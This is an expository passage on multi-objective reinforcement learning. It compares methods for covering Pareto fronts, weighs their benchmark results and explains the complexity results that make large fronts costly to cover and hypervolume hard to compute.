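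Hypervolume also depends on the reference point. If the designer moves it from (0, 0) to (2, 3), only B contributes to the hypervolume of A, B and C. Hayes and colleagues add that hypervolume does not measure value to a user. One extreme policy that nobody wants can raise it a lot, while a useful policy close to existing ones may hardly change it.

Expected utility is easier to interpret, but because it is an average, it can hide a large loss for a few users. Dropping B lowers expected utility by only 0.05, yet a user with w = 3/8 loses 0.625, or 9% of the best available score. Hayes and colleagues describe a companion measure, maximum utility loss, which measures this worst case. Expected utility also depends on which weight vectors the evaluator tries. On a grid with steps of 0.5, the only values of w are 0, 0.5 and 1, and dropping B appears to cause no loss.

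The choice of weight vectors also links expected utility to the policy cap. If the evaluator uses only the n vectors that each put all the weight on one objective, expected utility equals the utilitarian objective divided by n. A set of policies that does well on mixed weights may not do well on the utilitarian objective.

All three measures rely on estimated value vectors. Hayes and colleagues warn that these estimates can be noisy or biased, and recommend a separate, thorough evaluation of each policy before choosing among them.

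### Moving a population towards the front

Training a neural network policy once can take millions of simulated steps, so newer methods reuse policies they have already trained. PGMORL, a common baseline, keeps a population of policies and fits a model to predict which pairs of policy and weight vector will improve the set most.

Hu and Luo (2024), in *PA2D-MORL*, replace the prediction with a calculation. Their method first trains eight policies briefly, using evenly spaced weights. In each later generation, it divides the objective space into sectors by angle, ranks the policies in each sector by their distance from the reference point, and picks one of the best few at random. It then computes the MGDA weights for each chosen policy, which give a direction that improves every objective, and trains the policy for several iterations with those weights. For two objectives with gradients $g_1$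 and $g_2$, the weights have a simple formula:

$$\alpha_1 = \max\left(0,\; \min\left(1,\; \frac{(g_2-g_1)^\top g_2}{\lVert g_1-g_2\rVert^2}\right)\right), \qquad \alpha_2 = 1-\alpha_1$$

MGDA stops when a policy reaches the front, so it does not spread policies along the front. A third of the way through training, PA2D-MORL therefore starts using half its updates to fill gaps. It finds policies whose nearest neighbours are far away and trains the two policies on either side of each gap in opposite directions to cover the space between them. It also trains the best policy for each objective further on that objective alone, which extends the ends of the front.

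Hu and Luo tested PA2D-MORL on seven simulated robot tasks, six with two objectives and one with three. Most of the tasks trade speed against energy use. The method had the highest average hypervolume on all seven, beating PGMORL by between 0.1% on the half-cheetah and 24% on the swimmer. Without gap filling, it fell behind PGMORL on four tasks, though by less than 1% on three of them, and its sparsity on the walker task became about thirteen times worse.

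### Extending the front under constraints

C-MORL, which Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduce in *Efficient Discovery of Pareto Front for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, starts with a small weight sweep and then extends the resulting front. The sweep usually trains six policies for two or three objectives. The method also saves intermediate versions, discards dominated ones, and selects policies in thinly covered regions by their crowding distance. For policy π, this is

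$$D(\pi) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{V_i^{+}-V_i^{-}}{V_i^{\max}-V_i^{\min}}$$

Here $V_i^{+}$ and $V_i^{-}$ are the next higher and next lower values of objective i in the set, and the denominator is that objective's full range. In the set of A, B, C and the policy at (9, 5), B has a crowding distance of 0.7 + 0.67 = 1.37 and the policy at (9, 5) has 0.5 + 0.67 = 1.17, so C-MORL would extend B before the policy at (9, 5). C-MORL selects the best policy for each objective automatically, because that policy has no neighbour on one side.

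From each selected policy, C-MORL then moves in n directions, one per objective. To move towards objective l, it repeatedly solves

$$\pi_{r+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; V_l(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad V_i(\pi) \ge \beta\, V_i(\pi_r) \;\text{ for all } i \ne l$$

With β = 0.9, the other objectives may each lose up to 10% per step. Suppose the car service starts at B, can mix A and B at random, and moves towards the hurried passenger. The first step takes it from (7, 7) to about (7.9, 6.3), and the second to about (8.7, 5.7). Each step sets its limits relative to the previous policy, so the permitted losses accumulate and the method can move along the front. The rule needs positive values, because 90% of a negative value is higher than the value itself.

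In practice, C-MORL replaces the constraints with a penalty that grows without limit as a policy approaches one of them:

$$\max_{\pi}\; V_l(\pi) + \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\ne l}\log\left(V_i(\pi)-\beta V_i(\pi_r)\right)$$

Under idealised conditions, this lowers the objective being maximised by at most (n − 1)/t. Liu and colleagues use t = 20, which gives a bound of 0.4 for nine objectives. The same setting would give a bound of about 50 for 1,000 objectives.

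On ten benchmarks with two to nine objectives, C-MORL had the highest hypervolume every time and the highest expected utility on nine. It did not always have the best (lowest) sparsity, but a set of policies can have low sparsity because it covers only a small part of the front. This happened on the humanoid robot, where GPI-LS had a sparsity close to zero but only 58% of C-MORL's hypervolume.

In the largest benchmark, the task is to control the heating of a three-floor building. It has nine objectives, because each floor has its own goals of keeping the temperature near the occupants' settings, limiting energy costs and avoiding sudden changes in power use. PGMORL, GPI-LS and another multi-policy method all exceeded the 100-hour time limit. Both baselines that finished were single networks that take the weights as an input. C-MORL's hypervolume was 9% higher than that of Q-Pensieve, the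 better of the two, but its expected utility was only 1% higher. These figures are consistent, because improving all nine values by 1% raises a hypervolume measured from zero by about 9%.

The expected utility figure is rough. For nine objectives, Liu and colleagues used weight steps of 0.5, which allow only 45 weight vectors. Nine of these put all the weight on one objective, and the other 36 split it equally between two, so the test includes no user who cares about three or more objectives.

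Smaller experiments suggest that the training budget matters at least as much as the selection rule. On a two-objective hopping robot with a fixed budget, starting from eleven policies instead of six lowered the hypervolume by 5%, because each policy got less training. Doubling the budget for six policies raised the hypervolume by 4%. On a three-objective task, selecting by crowding distance beat random selection by 5%, but the three random-selection runs differed from one another by more than that.

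### Tracking the front from its ends

*Population-Free Pareto Tracking for Sample-Efficient Multi-Policy MORL* (Zhao, Che et al., 2026) presents MPFT, a method that doesn't maintain a population of policies. MPFT first trains one policy for each objective alone. It then follows the Pareto front from each of these policies by alternating two kinds of update.

To move away from the specialist for objective i, MPFT takes a reverse step, which is an MGDA step with the weight of objective i fixed at zero. This improves the other objectives and usually worsens objective i. Ordinary MGDA steps on all the objectives then bring the policy back towards the front. Starting from the fast policy A, a reverse step would make the ride better for the carsick passenger but worse for the hurried one, and the ordinary steps would then improve it for both where possible. Repeating the cycle produces a series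 of policies from A towards C. Most of the experiments used one reverse episode for every two ordinary ones, and sparsity got worse when reverse episodes outnumbered ordinary ones.

Zhao and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the policies stay close to Pareto stationarity for any number of objectives, but not that the trails cover the whole front. A single trail also cannot cross between disconnected parts of the front. MPFT therefore trains an additional policy for the largest gap. It combines the best values found at the gap's edges into a target, and weights each objective by the ratio of its target value to its current value. For the gap between A and B, the target is (12, 7). If the new policy is at (6, 5), the ratios are 2 and 1.4, so the weights are about 0.59 and 0.41. Once the policy is in the gap, MPFT starts new trails from it. The rule for finding gaps covers two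 and three objectives. For more, Zhao and colleagues suggest first compressing the value vectors to three dimensions, which they acknowledge is a heuristic.

MPFT had the highest hypervolume on all six robot tasks, five with two objectives and one with three, and needed 78% fewer simulator interactions on average than PGMORL, PA2D-MORL and C-MORL. However, this version of MPFT used TD7, a learning algorithm that reuses stored experience, while the three competitors used PPO. When MPFT also used PPO, it still needed 66% fewer interactions, but it beat the best competitor on only three of the six tasks, and its hypervolume on the ant robot was less than half of C-MORL's. Tracking therefore seems to reduce the number of interactions needed, but much of the improvement in the policies came from TD7.

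Zhao and colleagues also ran the three older methods themselves in these experiments. Of the three, PA2D-MORL had the highest hypervolume on three tasks, C-MORL on two and PGMORL on one. PA2D-MORL and C-MORL each had a clear lead over PGMORL in their original papers, but not on these versions of the tasks.

For problems with four, six and nine objectives, Zhao and colleagues ran only a reduced version of MPFT, which follows a single trail and fills no gaps. On the nine-objective building task, this version achieved 4% higher hypervolume and 1% higher expected utility than C-MORL, with about a quarter as many interactions. Nearly all the baseline figures in this comparison are identical to those published by Liu and colleagues, so they probably don't come from new runs.

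It is surprising that one trail was enough, because a trail is one-dimensional and the front of a nine-objective problem can have up to eight dimensions. Perhaps the building's objectives largely rise and fall together, so its front is much simpler than a nine-objective front can be. It is also possible that hypervolume and a test with 45 weight vectors cannot detect how much of a nine-objective front a set of policies leaves uncovered.

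## Can one network stand in for the whole front?

On the nine-objective building task, the only baselines that finished within Liu and colleagues' time limit were single networks that take the preference weights as an input. Such a network is a preference-conditioned policy, meaning its action probabilities, π(a | s, w), depend on the weight vector w as well as the state s. *One Policy, Many Styles* (2026) defines the approach as using the same parameters for all preferences and changing the behaviour after training by changing w. One network could drive like the fast policy A when w is set for the hurried passenger, and like the gentle policy C when w is set for the carsick one.

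*Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, in which the algorithm draws a new weight vector for each training episode, feeds it to the network along with the state, and uses it to weight the n rewards. Good policies for similar weights often have much in common, and separate networks would each have to relearn the common parts.

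### Envelope Q-learning

Q-learning estimates the return that follows from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* (Yang, Sun and Narasimhan, 2019) replaces this estimate with a vector Q(s, a, w) of n expected returns, one for each reward function. A network takes s and the weights w as inputs and outputs this vector for every action. The policy takes the action whose vector has the highest weighted sum under w.

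When an action yields the reward vector r and leads to state s′, training moves the estimate towards the target

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q(s', a^*, w^*), \qquad (a^*, w^*) = \arg\max_{a',\,w'}\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, Q_i(s', a', w')$$

An older method, scalarized Q-learning, searches only over actions, using the predictions for the user's weights w. The envelope update also searches over the predictions for other weight vectors w′, but scores them all by w.

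Suppose that for weights of (0.4, 0.6) the network still predicts (2, 9), the values of policy C, which score 6.2. Training with weights of (0.3, 0.7) has already found policy B, whose values of (7, 7) score 7 under (0.4, 0.6). The envelope update can use B's values as the target immediately, whereas scalarized Q-learning or a separate training run would have to find B again for (0.4, 0.6). Stored experience can also be reused under any weights, because the weights change neither the transitions nor the n separate rewards.

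Yang and colleagues prove that after each exact update, the largest error in weighted value across all states, actions and weights is at most γ times its previous size. With γ = 0.9, ten updates leave at most 35% of the original error. In practice, a neural network only approximates the update, and the search over w′ covers only a sampled batch of weight vectors.

One test of envelope Q-learning uses a binary tree with a fruit on each of its 64 leaves and six objectives, one for each nutrient in the fruit. Every fruit is the best choice for some weights. Envelope Q-learning scored 0.987 out of 1 for finding the best fruits and no others, compared with 0.914 for scalarized Q-learning, and its average loss of utility was 0.6% rather than 1.6%. On a five-objective version of Super Mario, it roughly doubled average utility, from 163 to 321, although results varied widely across the five runs.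 A version that chose its training weights by optimistic linear support could not run on either task, because computing the corner weights becomes intractable beyond three objectives.

Both methods did worse on a tree with 128 fruits than on one with 32, though both trees had six objectives. The difficulty therefore depends on how many different policies the network has to represent, as well as on the number of objectives.

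### Asking for a return instead of giving weights

The network in *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé, 2022) instead takes as input a desired return vector and the number of steps in which to reach it, both specified by the user. It learns by supervised prediction, with actions as the labels.

The labels come from the network's own past episodes. Take the robot taxi that has three moves, and suppose it gives a ride at home, drives next door and gives a ride there, for a return of (1, 1). This episode produces three training examples:

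| Location | Moves left | Return from here on | Action to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 3 | (1, 1) | Give a ride |
| Home | 2 | (0, 1) | Drive next door |
| Next door | 1 | (0, 1) | Give a ride |

Given a desired return of (1, 1), the trained network should repeat this plan, which no weighted sum selects. During an episode, the algorithm subtracts each reward from the desired return, so the network's input always includes the return still to be earned.

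To find better policies, the algorithm picks a non-dominated return from its data and raises the target for one objective by a random amount, up to one standard deviation. If the network gets close to the new target, the episode joins the data and extends the known front. The data set has a fixed size, and the algorithm discards episodes whose returns are dominated or crowded together. The algorithm doesn't account for luck, so if a reckless action happens to end well, the network learns to associate it with a high return.

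Reymond and colleagues write that their method "scales efficiently with the number of objectives" because it uses one network. They tested it with two to nine objectives, 20 runs for each, on Walkroom, a grid with one dimension per objective. Each move gives a reward of −1 on the objective for its direction, and the episode ends at an uneven border. A competing method that trains separate policies became impractical to run beyond five objectives. They also measured the largest gap between the true front and the policies found. On this measure, an evolutionary method called MONES matched or beat the network with up to four objectives but did significantly worse with five or more.

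This supports the claim only for up to nine objectives and only relative to those two baselines. Walkroom is also unusually easy for a network that takes a desired return as input. A return of (−3, −5) means three moves along one axis and five along the other, so it is practically a set of directions. On most tasks, the network would have to learn how to achieve the return, and the user would have to choose n values that are attainable together. The fixed size of the data set is another limit, since Reymond and colleagues note that the number of optimal policies can grow exponentially with n.

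*Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance* (2024) keeps this earlier design but targets a smaller part of the front, where returns are more evenly spread across objectives.

### One policy with a smooth Tchebycheff utility

A conditioned network trained on weighted sums must reproduce the car service's sudden switch from A to B and cannot reliably offer the mixtures in between. Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, avoid this by training for the smooth Tchebycheff utility, which penalises weighted shortfalls from an ideal point and penalises the largest most heavily.

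The theory covers problems with finitely many states and actions, and it allows randomised policies. If all the weights are positive, exactly one attainable value vector maximises the utility, and it is Pareto optimal. Conversely, every point on the front maximises the utility for some positive weights. The maximiser is unique because maximising the utility is the same as minimising the sum of exponentials inside its logarithm. Each term is strictly convex in its own objective's value, so the sum is strictly convex and has only one minimum on the convex set of attainable value vectors.

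They also prove that if every weight is at least δ, the best value vector V(w) changes gradually with the weights:

$$\lVert V(w) - V(w')\rVert \le L\,\lVert w - w'\rVert$$

This justifies sweeping the weights to trace the front, but the constant L in the proof is enormous. It contains the factor $e^{\beta/\mu}$, where β is the largest distance from the ideal value to the worst attainable one and μ is the smoothing parameter. For β = 5 and μ = 0.1, that factor is about 5 × 10²¹. L also grows at least as fast as 1/δ², and δ can be at most 1/n. The true changes may be far smaller, but the bound is too loose to determine how many weight vectors a sweep needs.

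To find the best policy for given weights, Kubo and colleagues derive an algorithm called concave mirror descent policy iteration (CMDPI). Each iteration evaluates the current policy and uses the gradient of the utility to set temporary weights for the rewards. Suppose the car service is at B, the user's weights are equal, the ideal values are 12 and 9, and μ = 1. The hurried passenger is 5 below the ideal and the carsick passenger 2 below, so the hurried passenger's reward gets about 4.5 times the weight. The algorithm then estimates the return Q(s, a) under the combined reward, with a penalty for moving away from the current policy, and updates

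$$\pi_{k+1}(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_k(a \mid s)\, \exp\left(\frac{Q(s,a)}{\alpha}\right)$$

If two actions start out equally likely and their Q-values differ by α, the better one becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other.

After k iterations, the utility is within C/k of the best possible. The constant C is proportional to the square of the product of the largest weight and the largest total reward in one step. With 1,000 reward functions that each give at most 1, the squared product is at most 1 for equal weights, but can approach a million for a user who cares almost entirely about one reward function.

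The deep version uses an actor network to choose actions and a critic network to predict n returns, and both take w as an input. It draws random weights for each episode and again for each update. It has to estimate the ideal point from the highest rewards seen so far. Kubo and colleagues test deep CMDPI and a simpler variant, PCSAC, which has no penalty for moving away from the previous policy.

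The comparison covered six methods on eight tasks with discrete actions and two to six objectives. Each method ran with eight random seeds, for two million steps per run. The table gives average ranks, where 1 is best.

| Method | Hypervolume | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| CMDPI | 1.75 | 3.12 |
| PCSAC | 3.00 | 3.50 |
| PreCo (conditioned network) | 3.75 | 3.38 |
| CAPQL (weighted sum with entropy bonus) | 4.12 | 3.50 |
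| C-MORL (separate policies) | 4.12 | 3.62 |
| Plain weighted sum (conditioned network) | 4.25 | 3.88 |

CMDPI clearly leads on hypervolume, but its lead on expected utility is much smaller than the uncertainty of about half a rank. It had the highest expected utility on only one task, and the lowest on the lunar lander. On the six-objective fruit tree, its hypervolume was almost three times that of the plain weighted sum, but its expected utility was only 14% higher. C-MORL ranked far lower here than in its original paper, so its ranking, like PA2D-MORL's, seems to depend heavily on who runs the comparison.

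Kubo and colleagues used PCSAC for eight simulated robots with two or three objectives because the full CMDPI update was hard to keep stable. PCSAC tied for the best hypervolume rank among methods that learn directly from experience. A version that also learns a model of the environment had the best hypervolume and expected utility on six of the eight tasks, compared with two other model-based methods. These experiments don't show how the method would behave with dozens of objectives, and the theory does not cover neural networks.

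### Does the behaviour follow the weights?

Hypervolume and expected utility depend only on the set of outcomes a network can produce, not on which weights produce which outcome. Suppose a faulty network drives like A for the carsick passenger, like C for the hurried one, and like B in between. Its hypervolume is still 68 and its expected utility is still 8.67. The expected utility calculation assumes each user gets the best policy in the set, but a carsick passenger who gives no weight to speed gets a utility of 3 instead of 9.

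De las Heras Molins and colleagues tested this on three games, each with three objectives, by comparing a conditioned network with an ordinary one that receives no weights. The ordinary network had the higher expected utility on two of the three games. They therefore propose a direct check, the rank correlation between an objective's weight and its return. In Tetris, the correlations were 0.87, 0.73 and 0.70, so raising an objective's weight generally raised its return. In Snake, the correlation was 0.96 for avoiding death but −0.66 for eating corpses, where a higher weight tended to go with a lower return.

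A network can also behave nearly the same way for all weights. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a training term that encourages different behaviour for nearby weights, but this behaviour may not be what the user wanted.

Evidence is mixed on whether one shared network performs as well as specialised ones. *Preference-Conditioned Gradient Variations for Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity* (2024) notes that conditioned policies have done worse at a given preference than specialised policies, so its method stores specialised policies as well. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) found that a single language model that receives the preference weights as text in its prompt matched or beat methods that keep several models. It used about a tenth of the compute needed to train one model per preference. They tested at most three objectives.

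### What changes with hundreds of weights

A weight-conditioned network avoids storing a separate policy for every point on a weight grid, which grows very quickly with the number of objectives. But it still has to perform well at weights not seen in training, which are nearly all of them when there are hundreds of objectives.

With many objectives, random sampling also misses users who care mostly about one of them. If the algorithm draws weight vectors uniformly, the chance that one objective gets more than half the weight is $n/2^{n-1}$. That is 75% for three objectives, 2% for ten and about 10⁻²⁸ for a hundred. With 1,000 objectives, the largest weight averages only 0.0075, so the network would train almost entirely on compromises among hundreds of objectives. But Ivanov and Ben-Porat's users each put all the weight on one objective, so the network would have to extrapolate to all of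 them.

A designer who knows this can train on just those n weight vectors. The weight input then becomes a label for the user, which is a poor basis for generalising because any two of these vectors are equally far apart, even when the users have neighbouring target speeds and want almost the same behaviour. Giving the network the target speed itself would capture that similarity, with one number instead of 1,000.

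The choice of training weights matters even with two objectives. Lee and colleagues found that sampling mostly balanced weights worked for harmlessness and helpfulness. For humour and helpfulness, the same sampling produced a collapsed front, and sampling near the extremes restored it. Their method, MAESTRO, therefore shifts the sampling distribution during training towards the weights where the current model performs worst. The distribution has one parameter per objective, so it stays manageable as n grows, but with hundreds of objectives it could not focus on many separate regions of poor performance at once.

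The amount of data need not be the main obstacle. Wang (2026), in *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models*, studies problems with S states, A actions and known reward functions, where a simulator can return a random next state for any state and action. To provide a policy within ε of the best for every weight vector, a learner needs on the order of

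$$\frac{S A H^3}{\varepsilon^2}\,\min\{S,\, \log(e\,n)\}$$

simulator calls, up to other logarithmic factors, where H = 1/(1 − γ). Going from 3 to 1,000 reward functions multiplies this by less than four. The reason is that all the weights share the same transitions, and a good model of those serves every user. However, Wang's method computes a policy from the stored data for each requested weight vector, and his analysis does not cover the cost of that computation. A conditioned network has to compress all those answers into one set of parameters, and the bound does not show that it can.

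### How many policies is that?

Whether a conditioned network counts as one policy depends on why the number of policies is capped. If the cap is there to limit memory or training compute, it makes sense to count networks. Lee and colleagues trained their model in about nine GPU-hours, less than half of what any alternative they tested needed.

For safety review, it makes more sense to count each weight setting as a separate policy, because fixing the weight vector turns the network into an ordinary policy with its own value vector. If the whole network counted as one policy, Ivanov and Ben-Porat's cap of k policies would be meaningless, since every user could have a personal setting even with k = 1.

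With one adjustable number, a reviewer could plausibly test a few settings and infer the rest, since steps of 0.05 give only 21 settings. This is much less plausible with hundreds of weights, and in Snake, changing the weights can have the opposite of the intended effect. Kubo and colleagues' continuity theorem does not justify the inference either. It concerns exact solutions of small problems, and it bounds changes in expected return, which can stay almost the same while a rare, dangerous action becomes more likely.

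The safest reading is therefore that the cap limits the settings on offer. The designer would restrict the weight input to k tested vectors. If users can switch between settings during operation, the switches need testing too, and ten settings allow 90 different switches. When de las Heras Molins and colleagues changed the weights in the middle of a Tetris game, the behaviour took a moment to adjust because the network's memory still carried information from before the change.

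Even under this stricter count, a conditioned network can supply many candidates without further training. Running it at one setting gives estimates of all n returns, so a designer can evaluate thousands of settings and then choose k of them.

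## Why does the Pareto front outgrow any affordable set of policies?

A few thousand weight settings are enough for two or three objectives, but with a hundred objectives they leave almost every trade-off untried. Each added objective can add a dimension to the front, which multiplies the number of policies needed to cover it.

*Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Objectives* (Chatterjee, Majumdar and Henzinger, 2006) gives a small example with two reward functions. In the first state, action a leads to a state where the first reward is 1 at every step forever, and action b leads to a state where the same is true of the second reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, each action yields a discounted return of 9 on its own reward function. A policy that picks a with probability x therefore has the value vector (9x, 9(1 − x)). Every x gives a different point on the front, so the front is a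 line segment.

With n such actions and n reward functions, a policy has n probabilities that sum to one, so n − 1 of them are free and the front has n − 1 dimensions. No front for n objectives can have more, because the values of n − 1 objectives determine the best attainable value of the last one.

### Counting grid points

Lin and colleagues estimate that if covering each dimension of the front takes $m$ policies, covering the whole front for $n$ objectives takes on the order of $m^{n-1}$. With ten policies per dimension, that is 10 policies for two objectives, 100 for three and a billion for ten.

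A grid of weight vectors grows more slowly. If the step is 1/H, each weight vector is a way of dividing H equal units among n objectives, and the number of ways is

$$\binom{H+n-1}{n-1}$$

| Objectives n | Weight vectors, steps of 0.1 | Weight vectors, steps of 1/n |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 3 |
| 3 | 66 | 10 |
| 10 | 92,378 | 92,378 |
| 100 | 4.3 × 10¹³ | 4.5 × 10⁵⁸ |
| 1,000 | 2.9 × 10²³ | 10⁶⁰⁰ |

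Even at one second per training run, the grid with steps of 0.1 for 100 objectives would take more than a million years.

For large n, the middle column grows like n¹⁰/10!, which is polynomial rather than exponential. It grows this slowly only because the grid becomes too coarse to be useful. With steps of 0.1, at most ten weights can be above zero, so every grid vector for 100 objectives gives zero weight to at least 90 of them. A user who cares equally about all 100 needs a weight of 0.01 on each, but the nearest grid vectors put 0.1 on ten objectives and zero on the rest. A regular grid contains the equal weighting only if its steps are 1/n or smaller, and with steps of 1/n the number of vectors nearly quadruples with each new objective.

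### When almost nothing is dominated

Many methods keep their sets of policies small by discarding dominated ones, which works less and less well as n grows. Suppose the values of two policies are independent random numbers with no ties. The first policy is better on any given objective with probability 1/2, so it is better on all n with probability $2^{-n}$. The second is equally likely to be better on all of them. The probability that neither dominates the other is therefore

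$$1 - 2\cdot 2^{-n} = 1 - 2^{1-n}$$

The table also gives the expected number of non-dominated policies among 1,000 random ones, and the probability for a pair when the objectives are correlated.

| Objectives n | Pair incomparable, independent values | Non-dominated among 1,000, independent values | Pair incomparable, correlation 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 29 | 0.50 |
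| 10 | 0.998 | 765 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 0.999998 | over 999 | 0.90 |

Among 1,000 random policies, discarding the dominated ones leaves seven or eight when there are two objectives, but removes fewer than one on average when there are 20. C-MORL and Pareto Conditioned Networks both discard dominated results and then thin out crowded regions. With many objectives, nearly all the selection would happen in the thinning step.

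The last column assumes that each value is the sum of two independent, normally distributed parts with equal variance. One part is shared by all objectives and could be general competence at the task, while the other is specific to each objective. Any two objectives then have a correlation of 1/2. Let C be the first policy's shared part minus the second's, and let $E_i$ be the same difference for the part specific to objective i. The first policy is better on all n objectives if every $E_i$ is greater than −C. Since −C and the $E_i$ are n + 1 independent quantities with the same distribution, −C is the smallest with probability 1/(n + 1). The second policy is equally likely to be better on everything, so the chance that one dominates the other is 2/(n + 1). For 100 objectives, that is about 2%, compared with about 10⁻³⁰ if the values were independent across objectives.

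Correlation probably helps most early in training, when some policies are simply better than others. Near the front, the differences are mostly trade-offs. In Chatterjee and colleagues' example, the two values always add up to 9, so no policy dominates another even with two objectives.

### Accepting a small loss

A finite set can cover an infinite front if the designer tolerates a small loss. For every possible solution, an ε-approximate Pareto set contains one that is worse by at most a factor of 1 + ε on each objective. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis prove in *On the Approximability of Trade-offs and Optimal Access of Web Sources* that such a set always exists, with a size polynomial in the problem size and 1/ε but exponential in the number of objectives.

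The proof divides the range of each objective into intervals whose upper end is 1 + ε times the lower end, and keeps one Pareto optimal solution from each combination of intervals that contains any. If all values lie between 1 and 100 and ε is 0.1, each objective has 49 intervals. The last objective doesn't need to be divided, because we can keep the policy that does best on it for each combination of intervals of the other n − 1. That takes at most 49 policies for two objectives, 2,401 for three and 1.6 × 10¹⁵ for ten. If the designer lets values fall short by a factor of two, each objective has only seven intervals, but the limit for ten objectives is still 40 million policies.

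These are upper limits, and a particular front may need far fewer policies, but some fronts do need exponentially many. In the earlier example, each user wants a different behaviour from a robot that can perform only one per episode. With 100 users, the values of any policy still add up to at most 1. One policy on the front divides its episodes equally among 50 of the users, giving each a value of 0.02. To match it within a factor of 1.1, another policy must give each of those 50 users at least 0.0182, and it can do that for at most 55 users.

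There are about 10²⁹ ways to choose 50 users from 100. A policy that gives 55 users enough can cover at most 3.5 million of those choices, the number of ways to pick 50 from 55. An approximate Pareto set for this problem therefore contains at least 2.9 × 10²² policies. For ten users, the same calculation gives a minimum of 252. These minimums follow from counting alone, so a faster computer or better algorithm cannot lower them.

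### Finding the approximate set

Papadimitriou and Yannakakis also show that, for a fixed number of objectives, an algorithm can build the set efficiently if and only if it can solve one problem quickly. Given a target for each objective, it must either return a solution that meets all the targets or report that no solution beats them all by a factor of 1 + ε. *Approximating Pareto Frontiers in Stochastic Multi-Objective Optimization via Hashing and Randomization* (Li, Jiang and Xue, 2026) describes the resulting search, which lays out a grid of targets separated by a constant factor, checks whether each is attainable, and finds the front between the attainable and unattainable points. The number of checks is again exponential in the number of objectives.

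If the objectives are linear and the feasible solutions form a convex set, optimising weighted sums is enough to approximate the Pareto front. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis first treat solutions whose objective values are within a factor of two of one another, using whole-number weights from 0 to 4n²/ε for n objectives. With three objectives and ε = 0.1, this gives 47 million weight vectors, although many of them are multiples of one another. They designed the algorithm for a proof, and practical methods such as optimistic linear support can need far fewer weight vectors. Even so, a bound that is polynomial for fixed n can be very large.

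Chatterjee and colleagues apply this result to Markov decision processes, which meet both conditions when we describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. An algorithm can therefore compute an ε-approximate Pareto set in time polynomial in the size of the decision process and in 1/ε, but exponential in n.

Checking a single trade-off takes much less computation. Chatterjee and colleagues test whether some policy achieves at least a given value on each objective by adding one linear constraint per objective to a linear programme. A thousand reward functions add a thousand constraints, and the running time stays polynomial. Approximating the whole front takes exponential time because of the number of trade-offs. Both results require known transition probabilities and a problem small enough to list every state, which excludes most robots and all language models.

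If policies must be deterministic, it is hard to check whether even one target is achievable. Chatterjee and colleagues prove this with a chain of states, each with a reward that the policy gives to either the first objective or the second. With rewards of 4, 7 and 9, tossing a fair coin in each state gives (10, 10) on average. No deterministic policy achieves this, because no selection of the three rewards adds up to 10. Deciding whether some of the rewards add up to a given total is the subset sum problem, which is NP-complete, so checking targets for deterministic stationary policies is also NP-complete, even with two objectives.

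If the same chain has 20 states and payments of 1, 2, 4 and so on, its deterministic policies have more than a million different value vectors. None dominates another, so all of them belong in the exact Pareto set. Mandow and colleagues (2020) find in *Multi-objective dynamic programming with limited precision* that the number of solutions is exponential or infinite in most interesting cases. They keep the number manageable by calculating values to limited precision.

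### Measuring hypervolume

Hypervolume also becomes harder to compute as objectives are added. *Approximating the volume of unions and intersections of high-dimensional geometric objects* (Bringmann and Friedrich, 2008) proves that computing it exactly is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP.

The proof turns a logical formula into a set of boxes. For example, in "(x₁ or x₂) and (x₂ or x₃)", each variable becomes an objective and each clause becomes a value vector, with a 1 for variables in the clause and a 2 for the others. The two clauses give (1, 1, 2) and (2, 1, 1). With the origin as the reference point, each vector dominates a box of volume 2, and the boxes overlap in a volume of 1, so the hypervolume is 3. This equals the number of true/false assignments that make the formula false, and subtracting it from the 8 possible assignments gives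 the 5 that make it true. An algorithm that computed hypervolume in time polynomial in the number of objectives could therefore count the solutions of any such formula, which is impossible unless P = NP.

Known exact algorithms for computing hypervolume become slow well before a hundred objectives. *A Box Decomposition Algorithm to Compute the Hypervolume Indicator* (2015) shows that for N policies and n objectives, the worst-case running time of one of them, WFG, is at least of order $N^{\lfloor n/2\rfloor}\log N$ and at most of order $N^{n-1}$. With 100 policies and ten objectives, these bounds are about 10¹⁰ and 10¹⁸ steps, ignoring constants and the logarithm.

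An estimate is much cheaper. Bringmann and Friedrich's sampling method picks a box with probability proportional to its volume and a random point inside it. It then draws boxes at random until it finds one that contains the point. Points in many boxes take fewer draws, which corrects for overlap. With probability at least 3/4, the estimate is within a factor of 1 ± ε after about

$$\frac{8\ln 8\,(1+\varepsilon)\,N}{\varepsilon^2}$$

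draws, each of which compares at most n pairs of numbers. For 1,000 policies and an error of 1%, that is 170 million draws, which is practical even with 1,000 objectives.

Interpreting the result is a bigger problem. If every value rises by 1%, a hypervolume measured from zero grows by a factor of 2.7 with 100 objectives and about 21,000 with 1,000. A huge difference in hypervolume may therefore reflect a difference in returns too small for any user to notice.

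### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

Some published limits on hypervolume algorithms assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which held that the running time of every algorithm for 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether any assignment satisfies a formula whose clauses have three variables each. OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted ETH in October 2026. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that bounds derived from ETH may still be true, but ETH no longer supports them. He adds that the new algorithm yields no new result for subset sum, the problem on which Chatterjee and colleagues' hardness result is based.

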